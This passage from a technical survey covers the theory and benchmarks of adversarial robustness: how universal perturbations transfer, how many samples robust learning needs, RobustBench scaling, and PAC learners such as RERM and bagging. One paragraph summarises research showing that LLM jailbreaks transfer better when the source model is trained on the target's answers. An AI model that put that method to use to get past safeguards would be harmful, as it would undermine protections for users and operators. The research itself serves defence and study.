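That calculation is about measuring an attack, but more inputs can also help an attacker find a better one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this for image classifiers in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. Their method keeps adjusting the surrogate's weights and the training images so that the perturbation has to work against many nearby versions of both. With VGG19 as the surrogate, going from 500 images to 10,000 raised the fooling rate on VGG19 itself by only 1.3 points, to 97.8%, but raised it on ResNet152 from 41.6%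 to 55.8%. More images can therefore improve a perturbation's transfer to other models even when they barely improve it on the surrogate.

The table compares adding images with adding a surrogate in the same experiments. It gives fooling rates on three networks that the attacker did not use.

| Surrogates | Images | GoogLeNet | ResNet152 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 500 | 50.0% | 43.6% | 89.0% |
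| VGG16 | 10,000 | 57.2% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| VGG16 and AlexNet | 500 | 56.2% | 42.6% | 82.7% |
| VGG16 and AlexNet | 10,000 | 66.3% | 51.5% | 91.3% |

On GoogLeNet, adding AlexNet as a second surrogate helped the attack nearly as much as adding 9,500 images. It made little difference on ResNet152 and weakened the attack on VGG19, a close relative of VGG16. A second surrogate makes the perturbation less specific to the first one's family, which hurts the attack if the target belongs to that family.

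More images improved every result in the table, but the attack still transferred much better to similar models than to dissimilar ones. With 10,000 images, the perturbation built on VGG19 alone fooled the closely related VGG16 on 95.5% of images and AlexNet on 49.8%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that average success levels off as the number of images grows. More images can make up for missing surrogate models only while the attack is still overfitting its images. After that, the attacker needs different models.

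Training an attack on one model similar to the target may work better than training it on several dissimilar ones. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks transfer better when they are strong on the source model and when the source and target models represent text similarly. Training the source model on the target's answers to harmless prompts made jailbreaks built on it transfer better, so an attacker who can query the target can make a source model more similar to it.

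## Distributions on which robust learning needs more data

A defender facing per-input attacks has to find a model with low robust error. On some distributions, this takes many more examples than finding a model that is merely accurate, while on others it takes no more. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) worked out a simple case of each in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

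### Two noisy clouds

In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg.

Here θ is an unknown vector with d coordinates and length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The vector g is noise, with an independent standard normal value in each coordinate. The inputs therefore form two clouds, one around θ and one around −θ. The attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε.

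From a single example, the learner can compute w = yx, which is θ plus noise, and label each new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. Multiplied by the true label, w·x′ has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of about σ√(d(1 + σ²)), or roughly σ²√d if σ is well above 1. The predicted label is therefore usually correct when σ² is small compared with √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example gives an error of at most 1%, with high probability, if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

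This works even when w is mostly noise, because the noise in a new input is independent of the noise in w and the two rarely line up. An attacker can make them line up by shifting each coordinate of the input by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That drop can be as large as εd√(1 + σ²), which exceeds d even for a small ε if σ is large.

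More examples help because the learner can average them. With n examples, the noise in w shrinks to σ/√n, and the attack lowers the score by at most about εd√(1 + σ²/n). For small ε, this stays below d once n is larger than about ε²σ². At the highest noise level allowed, that threshold is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of at most 1% when ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For weaker attacks, one example is still enough.

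No other learning method can do much better. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). Let m be the learner's best estimate of θ, which is n/(σ² + n) times the average of the vectors yx. Given only the training data, positive inputs should cluster around m and negative ones around −m. An attacker who shifts positive inputs by −m and negative ones by +m moves both clusters to the same place, so any classifier learned from that data is wrong half the time.

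The attacker can do this whenever no coordinate of m is larger than ε. Each coordinate of m is normally distributed with variance n/(σ² + n), and the largest of d such values is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations. The attack is therefore possible until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2 ln d), which is of order ε²√d/ln d. The proof has 8 in place of 2, which doesn't change the rate, and the rate matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor.

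This attack is almost universal because it uses only two shifts, m and −m, which the attacker can compute from the defender's training data without seeing the model. An attacker restricted to one fixed shift could still cause errors on at least a quarter of inputs on average by using whichever of the two does more damage. Too little training data can therefore leave every possible model open to a universal attack.

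### An example with 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55 and d^(1/4) is about 7.4. The table gives typical error rates for the averaging classifier when σ = 4 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1.

| Examples | No attack | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 28% | 98% |
| 2 | under 0.001% | 3% | 82% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 0.03% | 26% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.8% |

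With one training example, the classifier is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but nearly always wrong under the stronger attack. A robust classifier exists, since one that used the true θ would err on fewer than one input in 100 billion even at ε = 1/2. The learner only needs more data, in this case eight examples instead of one.

The published constants are not very informative for a problem of this size. For ε = 1/4 and σ up to 0.23, the upper bound is 222 examples, but a more exact theorem in the same paper, which the bound simplifies, guarantees the same 1% robust error from a single example for any ε up to 0.33. The lower bound is less than one example. The theorems therefore show how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but they don't estimate that number for real images. They also compare robust and ordinary learning on the same distribution, so they are compatible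 with distribution-free bounds, which compare the worst case for robust learning with the worst case for ordinary learning.

### Data that are nearly black and white

In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern yθ with probability 1/2 + τ. One example again gives an error of at most 1%, as long as τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072, a τ of 0.166 is enough, which means each coordinate matches the pattern about two thirds of the time.

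If ε exceeds 3τ (about 0.5 in this case), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it learns from. For smaller ε, the number of examples a linear classifier needs may again grow like √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

A nonlinear step removes the need for extra examples. Before classifying, the learner replaces every nonnegative coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. A shift smaller than 1 can't change the sign of a coordinate that started at +1 or −1, so this step restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1% at any ε below 1. Ordinary learning takes about the same number of examples in both models, but the number needed for robust learning differs by a factor of about √d.

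The rounding step relies on knowing that the true values are +1 and −1. Schmidt and colleagues note that prior knowledge could also get around the Gaussian lower bound, which applies to methods that must work for most values of θ.

### A gap that grows exponentially

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a distribution with a much larger gap. Every coordinate except the last is a random sign, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last coordinate is δ times the label, for some tiny δ.

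A classifier can be accurate without any training data by using the sign of the last coordinate. But an attacker who can shift that coordinate by δ can set it to zero, and the classifier must then use the rule φ to predict the label from the other coordinates. A classifier that uses φ is perfectly robust to any shift smaller than 1. However, φ is arbitrary, so the training examples give no information about combinations of those coordinates that they don't include. With 23 coordinates in total, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learner's robust accuracy can then exceed 50.6% on average over the possible rules, and guessing would give 50%.

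The number of examples has to grow exponentially with the dimension. Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough whenever the inputs lie in a bounded region and some classifier is robust to shifts of up to ε in each coordinate. In that case, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a classifier that is robust to shifts of up to ε/2.

These distributions are artificial. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal results assume a distribution this simple. Experiments are needed to show whether photographs behave similarly.

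Prach and Lampert looked for weak but informative features in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images they account for. After they removed the first 512 components, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. A robust classifier can't rely on patterns this faint. The 16 strongest components account for 72% of the variation but are less informative, and an ordinary network using only these classified 43% of test images correctly.

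The researchers then combined the 16 strongest components with the faint ones and left out those in between. Ordinary training still reached 86% on test images, but robust training reached only 35%. CIFAR-10 thus somewhat resembles the artificial example, though ordinary images also contain the middle components, which evidently help robust classifiers.

### Robust accuracy on real images

Schmidt and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of training images on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and SVHN (house numbers, with over 600,000 training images). They used adversarial training, which attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the attacked version correctly. On all three datasets, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN was large enough to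 show both kinds of accuracy levelling off, and ordinary accuracy did so with far fewer images.

MNIST images are nearly black and white, like the inputs in the Bernoulli model. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed thresholding step, the network needed far fewer images to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, and both results fit the theory.

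CIFAR-10 also had a very large robust generalization gap, about 50 percentage points. A network trained on all 50,000 training images withstood attacks on nearly all of them but on only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unattacked test images correctly, so the attacks caused most of the failures. On MNIST, the gap was small and robust accuracy was about 90%.

This failure became known as robust overfitting. A network that withstands attacks on its whole training set has enough capacity to be robust on those images, so its failure on test images is hard to blame on its size. Prach and Lampert reached the same conclusion with networks whose output can't change by more than the input does. In such a network, a wide enough margin between the scores of the top two classes proves that no small perturbation can change the predicted label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images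 labelled correctly with such a margin. One of these networks achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for perturbations far larger than those usually tested, but did much worse on test images.

In their scaling experiment, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Training made proportionally more passes over smaller sets, so total computation stayed the same. More computation on the same images helped much less. Gains of five points per doubling can't continue indefinitely, and on MNIST the curve flattened as accuracy approached 100%.

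Researchers track progress on CIFAR-10 with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that usually lets attackers change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. It runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and adds results from stronger attacks where they exist. A model from the 2020 paper *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* has a robust accuracy of 53.42%. The best entry scores 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Another entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Each score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it.

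### More data and ordinary accuracy

Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that more data can make this drop larger. They compare a standard and a robust linear classifier trained on the same n examples, and define the gap as the difference between their average losses on unattacked test data. The loss is −y(w·x), and no weight may exceed a fixed size.

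With this loss, standard training gives every coordinate a weight of the maximum size, with the same sign as the training average of y times that coordinate. Robust training does the same if the average exceeds ε in absolute value. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because an attacker could reverse the coordinate's contribution.

With few examples, the averages are so noisy that the coordinates robust training discards point the wrong way almost as often as the right way, so discarding them does little harm. As the number of examples n grows, more of them point the right way, so robust training discards useful information and the gap widens. If a coordinate's true average μ is larger than the attack strength ε, the measured average eventually settles above ε, robust training keeps the coordinate, and the gap closes. If every μ is smaller than ε, the gap keeps growing towards a positive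 limit.

Take μ = 1 and σ = 4 in every coordinate, as in the earlier example. For ε = 1/2, the theorem guarantees that the gap keeps growing until there are at least 23 examples, and a direct calculation shows that it peaks at about 55. For any ε above 1, the gap keeps growing however many examples are added.

This result does not imply that more data increases robust error, since the gap concerns unattacked inputs. The loss is also unusual in that it rewards large scores without limit, so a wider gap in loss need not mean a wider gap in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unattacked images than standard models with the same architecture. But RobustBench shows no sign that more data makes this worse. Its entries for one large network, WideResNet-70-16, range from 85.29% accuracy on unattacked images with no added data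 to 93.25% with 50 million added images.

### What unlabelled and generated images contribute

The Gaussian example shows why unlabelled data can help. One labelled example yields a classifier that is right on 99.96% of unattacked inputs. The learner can use this classifier to label seven more inputs and then average all eight, which works almost as well as if all eight had come with labels. Robust learning still needs on the order of √d inputs, but only one label. Prach and Lampert describe the same approach for real data, with a standard network supplying the labels. In their artificial example, the standard network would label every input correctly, but the learner would still need exponentially many inputs.

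Generated images have had a large effect on CIFAR-10 results. The table lists RobustBench entries for WideResNet-70-16. The last row refers to data from outside CIFAR-10, which RobustBench counts separately from generated images.

| Added training data | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated images | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
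| 50 million images from better generators | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Data from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |

The entries come from several papers with different training methods, so the added images may not account for all of the gains. The cleanest comparison is between the first and last rows, which come from the same paper and show a gain of 8.7 points from outside data. Among the generated sets, image quality seems to matter more than number. Going from 1 million to 100 million images added 1.9 points, while switching to 50 million images from better generators added another 4.6.

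Generated images help even though a generator trained only on CIFAR-10 contains no information beyond those images and the assumptions its designers built in. Those assumptions are a form of prior knowledge, which Schmidt and colleagues suggested might get around their lower bound. A generator can also supply endless variations, so the classifier no longer trains on the same 50,000 images repeatedly and has less chance to memorize them.

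### Scaling laws and human performance

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these effects systematically. They trained networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million generated images from sources of varying quality, showing the network nearly every image only once. They then fitted the test loss under attack with the formula

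L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. E is a floor that neither can lower. Poorer images raise both B and E. For one of the best generators the fitted floor was 0.56, and for a hypothetical perfect one it was 0.48.

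Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to divide computation between network size and data, and the resulting model leads RobustBench. They trained it on 300 million distinct generated images mixed with real ones. Another of their models, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

The formula also implies that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. This is a long extrapolation from models that score in the low seventies, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for an independent explanation. They asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. Assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 images the model got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

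If people can't name the object in an attacked image, the original label may no longer be right. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the object had become unrecognizable or looked like something else. Excluding these images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The agreement between the formula and the human estimate is suggestive, but three colleagues are a small sample, and the assumption about the other 7,371 images favors people. The attacks were designed to fool the network, and perturbations designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further, so 90% does not measure human robustness in the sense of robust error. It is clearer that some of the remaining errors on this benchmark come from its labels. The model is still about 17 points below the human estimate, and Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that closing the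 gap by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

### Scale without adversarial training

All the models on the CIFAR-10 scaling curve learned from attacked images. Ordinary training on very large datasets seems to add much less robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct classification into a wrong one. Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data went with a 3.2-percentage-point drop in the average attack success rate.

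Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and model size alone predicted robustness much better than the amount of data did. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a drop of only 0.46 points in attack success, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. On this estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower attack success by about two points. The quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. The model with the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, less than a hundredth of the number in the largest dataset. But the 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

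Zimmerli and colleagues tested only black-box changes, such as random shifts in colour, geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and noise, and artistic renderings. A worst-case attack, which searches for the most damaging change to each image, would probably succeed far more often. The measured success rates are therefore not estimates of robust error, and the trend might look different under worst-case attacks.

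## Robust learning in the worst case over distributions

Schmidt and colleagues, like Prach and Lampert, counted the examples needed for robust learning on distributions they designed. A defender who knows nothing about the distribution needs enough examples for any distribution. From here on, d is the VC dimension of the class H, ε is the permitted error, and p is the number of coordinates in an input. For ordinary learning, theorists know the required number up to a constant factor. It is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. Until August 2026, the best general bound for robust learning could be exponentially larger in d. Two papers have since proved that the ordinary rates are enough, whatever modifications the attacker may make.

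### A class that no proper learner can learn

Ordinary learning usually chooses the classifier in H that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) does the same, but counts an error on a training example if any allowed modification of it makes the classifier wrong. Adversarial training approximates RERM for neural networks. RERM is a proper learner, meaning its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output a classifier outside H, such as a majority vote among members of H.

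*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can robustly learn. The smallest version of the construction has three inputs, all with the correct label +1, and three classifiers. Each classifier outputs −1 at a single point, which is a modification of a different input for each classifier, and +1 everywhere else. Each classifier is therefore robust on two of the inputs and fails on one.

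Suppose the data come from only two of the three inputs, with equal probability, and the learner sees one example. Some classifier in the class is robust on both of those inputs. The learner can rule out the classifier that fails on the input it saw, but has to guess between the other two. A wrong guess gives a robust error of 50%, so the average robust error is 25%.

The construction can be enlarged so that proper learners still fail when given more examples. For a learner that sees m examples, it uses 3m inputs, and each classifier fails on m of them. The data come from 2m of the inputs. For every proper learner, there is a choice of these 2m inputs for which its expected robust error is at least 1/4, and the error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues then combined the constructions for all m into one class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner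 can robustly learn from any number of examples.

The VC dimension stays so low because no two classifiers in a given version output −1 at the same point. To shatter two points, the class would need one classifier that outputs −1 on both and another that outputs −1 on only the first, so both would output −1 on the first point. The patterns of robust failure are much richer, since each classifier can fail on its own combination of inputs, and RERM cannot generalize over those patterns in this case, as it would need to.

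Ordinary learning is trivial on the same data, because every classifier in a given version labels every unmodified input correctly. The classifier that always outputs +1 is perfectly robust, but it isn't in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class also outputs +1 everywhere, because at most one classifier is wrong at any point.

### The first general learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d. Their learner runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data, each with a number of examples proportional to d. It combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which in each round gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. The learner stops boosting when the majority vote is right on every allowed modification of every training example, and then reduces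 the number of classifiers in the vote.

The guarantee comes from how few examples determine the final vote. If k of the m training examples are enough to reconstruct a classifier, there are at most mᵏ classifiers that the learner could have produced. The union bound, which earlier limited an attacker choosing among N strings, then applies with k ln m in place of ln N. A vote with no robust errors on the training data has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust error of at most

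(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

Here k is of order d·d*, where d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. A set of classifiers is shattered if every possible combination of their outputs occurs at some point, and d* is the size of the largest shattered set. The factor d* appears because a vote among about d* randomly chosen classifiers closely matches the full vote at every point at once.

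For linear classifiers, d* is about the same as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, d* can reach 2,047 and d·d* can reach 20,470. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on d could be made linear.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found an optimal learner for each combination of class and perturbation set, and showed that the 2019 learner can be far from optimal. They also defined a dimension that determines which combinations are learnable. This dimension is hard to compute because it comes from a graph that may be infinite, and they conjectured but did not prove that it is at most on the order of d.

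### Tolerance

If the attacker can choose from at most k modifications of each input, about d log(k)/ε examples are enough to learn robustly with a single RERM classifier in the realizable setting. For example, if the attacker may append any 20-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ln k is about 207.5. The bound doesn't cover modifications with continuous values, because there are infinitely many of them.

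Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, avoided this by giving the learner a slightly easier benchmark. The learner must withstand modifications within distance r, but they compare its robust error with the best that H can achieve against modifications within the larger distance (1 + γ)r. They argue that r is somewhat arbitrary anyway, because nobody knows the exact distance at which a change alters the right label.

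In a later paper, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, gave a short algorithm for the realizable case. It runs RERM once, using the larger distance, and then gives each input the majority label among the points within γr of it. This smoothing removes isolated points of failure like those in the class above. The smoothed classifier can fail only where the original one is wrong over a sizeable region, and a finite set of test points is enough to detect every such region. The required number of examples is of order

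(d log d + dp log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ)) / ε,

up to further logarithmic factors. The result is "almost proper", since it is a smoothed member of H. Strictly proper learning remains impossible for some classes of VC dimension 1, even with tolerance.

The bound is linear in d but also grows with the number of coordinates. For d = 10, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, it comes to about 1.5 million examples if we set the constants to 1 and ignore the further logarithms.

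### Choosing the modification before the classifier

The linear bound without tolerance came from bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s that trains one classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) used RERM to train each classifier. To build each resample, the algorithm picks a random number t between a quarter of the sample size and one less than the sample size, then draws t examples with replacement from the first t.

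The proof depends on whether the attacker chooses a modification before or after training. An attacker facing a single classifier can see the outcome of training and then look for a modification that defeats that classifier, but an attacker facing a vote needs one modification on which at least half of the classifiers fail. It is therefore enough to bound how often RERM fails at a modification that the attacker chose before training.

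Suppose the attacker fixes in advance a rule φ that assigns one modification φ(x) to every input x. Learning to label φ(x) correctly is an ordinary learning problem, with a VC dimension of at most d. In the realizable setting, RERM makes no training errors on it, because φ(x) is one of the modifications RERM takes into account. Ordinary learning theory then limits RERM's errors on fresh inputs. Montasser applies this to the worst possible φ and concludes that the share of inputs with a modification that defeats at least a fraction θ of the classifiers is at most a constant times d/(θ²m).

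In the 2019 construction, every classifier in a given version fails at some points, but no two fail at the same point. An attacker can therefore exploit these failures against a single classifier, but not against a vote among the classifiers.

Montasser's realizable bound has the optimal order, (d + log(1/δ))/ε, and confirms the 2022 conjecture. For the agnostic setting, he uses a general conversion from the 2019 paper, which adds a factor of log² m to the d term.

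### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same realizable rate and removed the extra logarithms from the agnostic rate. Their learner is the vote over all subsets of the training data mentioned in the first section, with RERM training a classifier on each of the 2ᵐ subsets. They call it binomial bagging because picking a random subset amounts to tossing a fair coin for each example.

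The proof for the realizable setting is a counting argument. Suppose some member of H makes no robust errors on a set of m examples. For each example i, we build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether any allowed modification of example i defeats it. Let q be the number of examples for which such a modification exists, and for each of these let zᵢ be one such modification. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

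RERM produces one classifier from each of the 2ᵐ subsets. The vote that failed on example i was among the 2^(m−1) classifiers trained without it. At least half of those, and so at least a quarter of all the classifiers, were wrong at zᵢ. This holds for each of the q failures, so the classifiers are wrong on at least q/4 of the points zᵢ on average.

It follows that at least one classifier in 16 is wrong on q/5 or more of these points. If the share were smaller, the average would be below

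(1/16) × q + (15/16) × q/5 = q/4,

even if every classifier in that share were wrong on all q points.

Now count the patterns of right and wrong answers that these classifiers can produce on the q points. Sauer's lemma, a basic result about VC dimension, says that a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)ᵈ patterns when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. The 2ᵐ/16 or more classifiers with many errors must share these patterns. At least one pattern, with q/5 or more errors, therefore comes from at least

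2ᵐ / (16 (eq/d)ᵈ)

different subsets.

The last step uses the fact that training on an example protects all of its modifications. If RERM's training set includes example i, its classifier is right at zᵢ. An error at zᵢ therefore reveals that example i was missing from the subset. All the subsets behind our pattern must lack the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets do. Comparing the two counts gives

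2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)ᵈ.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails when q is large, specifically for every q above 60d. The factor is as large as 60 mainly to cover d = 1. For d = 10, the inequality fails from q = 349, so there are at most 348 mistakes rather than the 600 that 60d gives.

Sauer's lemma applies with dimension d because each zᵢ is one fixed point at which many classifiers fail together. The argument would no longer hold if the attacker could pick a different modification for each classifier, because the number of failure patterns could then be far larger, as in the class that defeats proper learners.

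### From mistakes to sample sizes

When the m examples are independent draws, the one set aside is equivalent to a fresh example, so the expected robust error of a vote built from the other m − 1 is at most 60d/m. For d = 10, bringing this bound down to ε = 0.05 takes 12,000 examples, or about 7,000 if the sharper count of 348 replaces 60d = 600.

This bounds the average robust error over training sets, but a defender has only one training set. Markov's inequality would turn the average into a guarantee with 99% confidence, but would require a hundred times as many examples. To avoid this, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples, for every t from a quarter of the sample to all but one, and then take a majority of the votes. If this final majority fails on some modification, at least half of the votes fail on it too, so the majority's robust error is at most twice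 the average robust error of the votes. That average is unlikely to be far above its expected value, so confidence 1 − δ adds only the term log(1/δ)/ε to the number of examples.

The table compares the bounds for d = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. All constants are set to 1, so the figures are useful for comparing the formulas but not as actual sample sizes. The tolerant row assumes 3,072 coordinates and γ = 0.1, and its learner is measured against an easier benchmark.

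| Bound | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 learner, d* = 2,047 | 5.3 million | 14 billion |
| 2019 learner, d* = 10 | 15,000 | 11 million |
| Tolerant learning, 2025 | 1.5 million | 130 million |
| Bagging, August 2026 | 292 | 730,000 |
| Binomial bagging, September 2026 | 292 | 5,842 |
| Ordinary learning | 292 | 5,842 |

No learner can improve on the last two rows by more than a constant factor for every perturbation set, because one such set only lets the attacker leave the input unchanged. In that case robust learning is ordinary learning, and the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply.

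Robust learning takes far fewer examples than this for some perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can turn any input into any other. The learner then needs to consider only the two classifiers that ignore their input, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to tell which is right, even if H has infinite VC dimension.

### When no classifier is perfectly robust

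In the agnostic setting, RERM may fail on examples it trained on, so an error on an example no longer proves that the example was left out of the training subset. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the errors on kept examples with the errors on omitted ones. On the kept examples, RERM does at least as well as the best classifier for the whole sample. Rademacher complexity bounds the difference between the errors on the two groups, because a coin toss decides whether each example is kept.

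The learner also needs a better rule than a simple majority. It records what share of the classifiers outputs 1 on each input and averages these shares over votes built from different amounts of data. It then uses a held-out third of the examples to choose the cutoff with the fewest robust errors. If R* is the best robust error in H, the result has a robust error of at most

R* + C [ √(R*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ]

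with probability at least 1 − δ, for some constant C.

This improves on the plain agnostic rate when R* is small. With C = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.01, coming within five percentage points of the best classifier takes about 455 examples if R* is 1% and 2,300 if it is 30%. The plain formula gives 5,842 in both cases.

### How many times the learner must run RERM

In practice, the learner would vote with a random selection of the classifiers. Montasser's method needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) RERM runs in the realizable setting. The sampled version of binomial bagging needs a similar number for each of the many lengths t, with a little more for confidence. The runs are independent and can go in parallel, whereas boosting must finish each round before starting the next.

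The exponential quantity d* now appears in the number of training runs instead of the number of examples. For some classes, this is unavoidable. Montasser constructs classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to RERM can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many examples it has. For d = 10, 2,046 calls may not be enough. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three classifiers is enough to achieve the optimal rate.

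The case d = 1 shows the obstacle. Here d* = 3, so suppose the learner has made two calls and received two classifiers, neither of them perfectly robust. The class contains a pair of points u and v with these outputs:

| | First classifier | Second classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point u | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Point v | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each of the two classifiers gives u the same label as v, so no combination of their outputs can separate the two points, even though their correct labels differ. For more than two calls, a larger class contains a similar pair for any set of fewer than d* returned classifiers. The training data don't help, because Montasser shuffles the points at random in many separate regions, most of which contain no training data. In those regions, the learner can't tell which point is u and which is v.

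This lower bound applies to learners that can access the class only through RERM. A learner with direct access to the class might need fewer calls. The proof also uses artificial classes, and for linear classifiers d* is at most on the order of d.

A vote has a running cost as well, since every prediction requires the output of every classifier in it. Hanneke and Shaeiri show when a single member of H can stand in for the vote. The condition is that the class has a finite projection number, the smallest k of at least 2 with the following property. For any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a 1/k share of them dissent. A proper learner then needs a number of examples of order

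(k d log k + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The 2019 construction violates this condition. With m = 10, there are 30 inputs and about 30 million classifiers. At any point, at most one classifier differs from the majority label of +1, yet none outputs +1 everywhere. The projection number is therefore at least 30 million, and it grows without limit as m increases.

### Why the Gaussian result still holds

The new theorem is consistent with the gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved for two Gaussian clouds, because it compares only the hardest distribution for each kind of learning, and neither has to be the Gaussian one.

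In the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension 3,072. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the realizable formula gives about 308,000 examples for either kind of learning, again with constants set to 1. On the Gaussian data, one example was enough for ordinary learning and eight for withstanding the stronger attack. Both numbers are far below the worst case, so the theorem allows an eightfold difference between them, or a much larger one.

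The worst cases coincide because some distributions already make ordinary learning as hard as it can be. For example, the data may be 3,072 points, most of them rare, that linear classifiers can label in every possible way. The learner can only guess the label of a point it hasn't seen, whether or not an attacker is present. On the Gaussian data, ordinary learning is unusually easy, and the attacker removes that advantage.

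The theorem compares the two kinds of learning for the same class H, but a defender may need a larger class to be robust at all. In Prach and Lampert's artificial example, one coordinate is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a robust classifier has to implement an arbitrary rule for about 4.2 million combinations of signs. A class with a robust classifier for every such rule has a VC dimension d of at least 4.2 million, so the theorem allows for millions of examples. The larger d accounts for the extra examples, and the rates stay the same.

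### Conditions on the guarantee

The learner must know the perturbation set, since RERM has to check every modification in it. Ashtiani and colleagues call this a major drawback of the standard formulation, because the learner can't know exactly what an attacker will do. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside the set. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners that have access to attacks instead of a description of the set.

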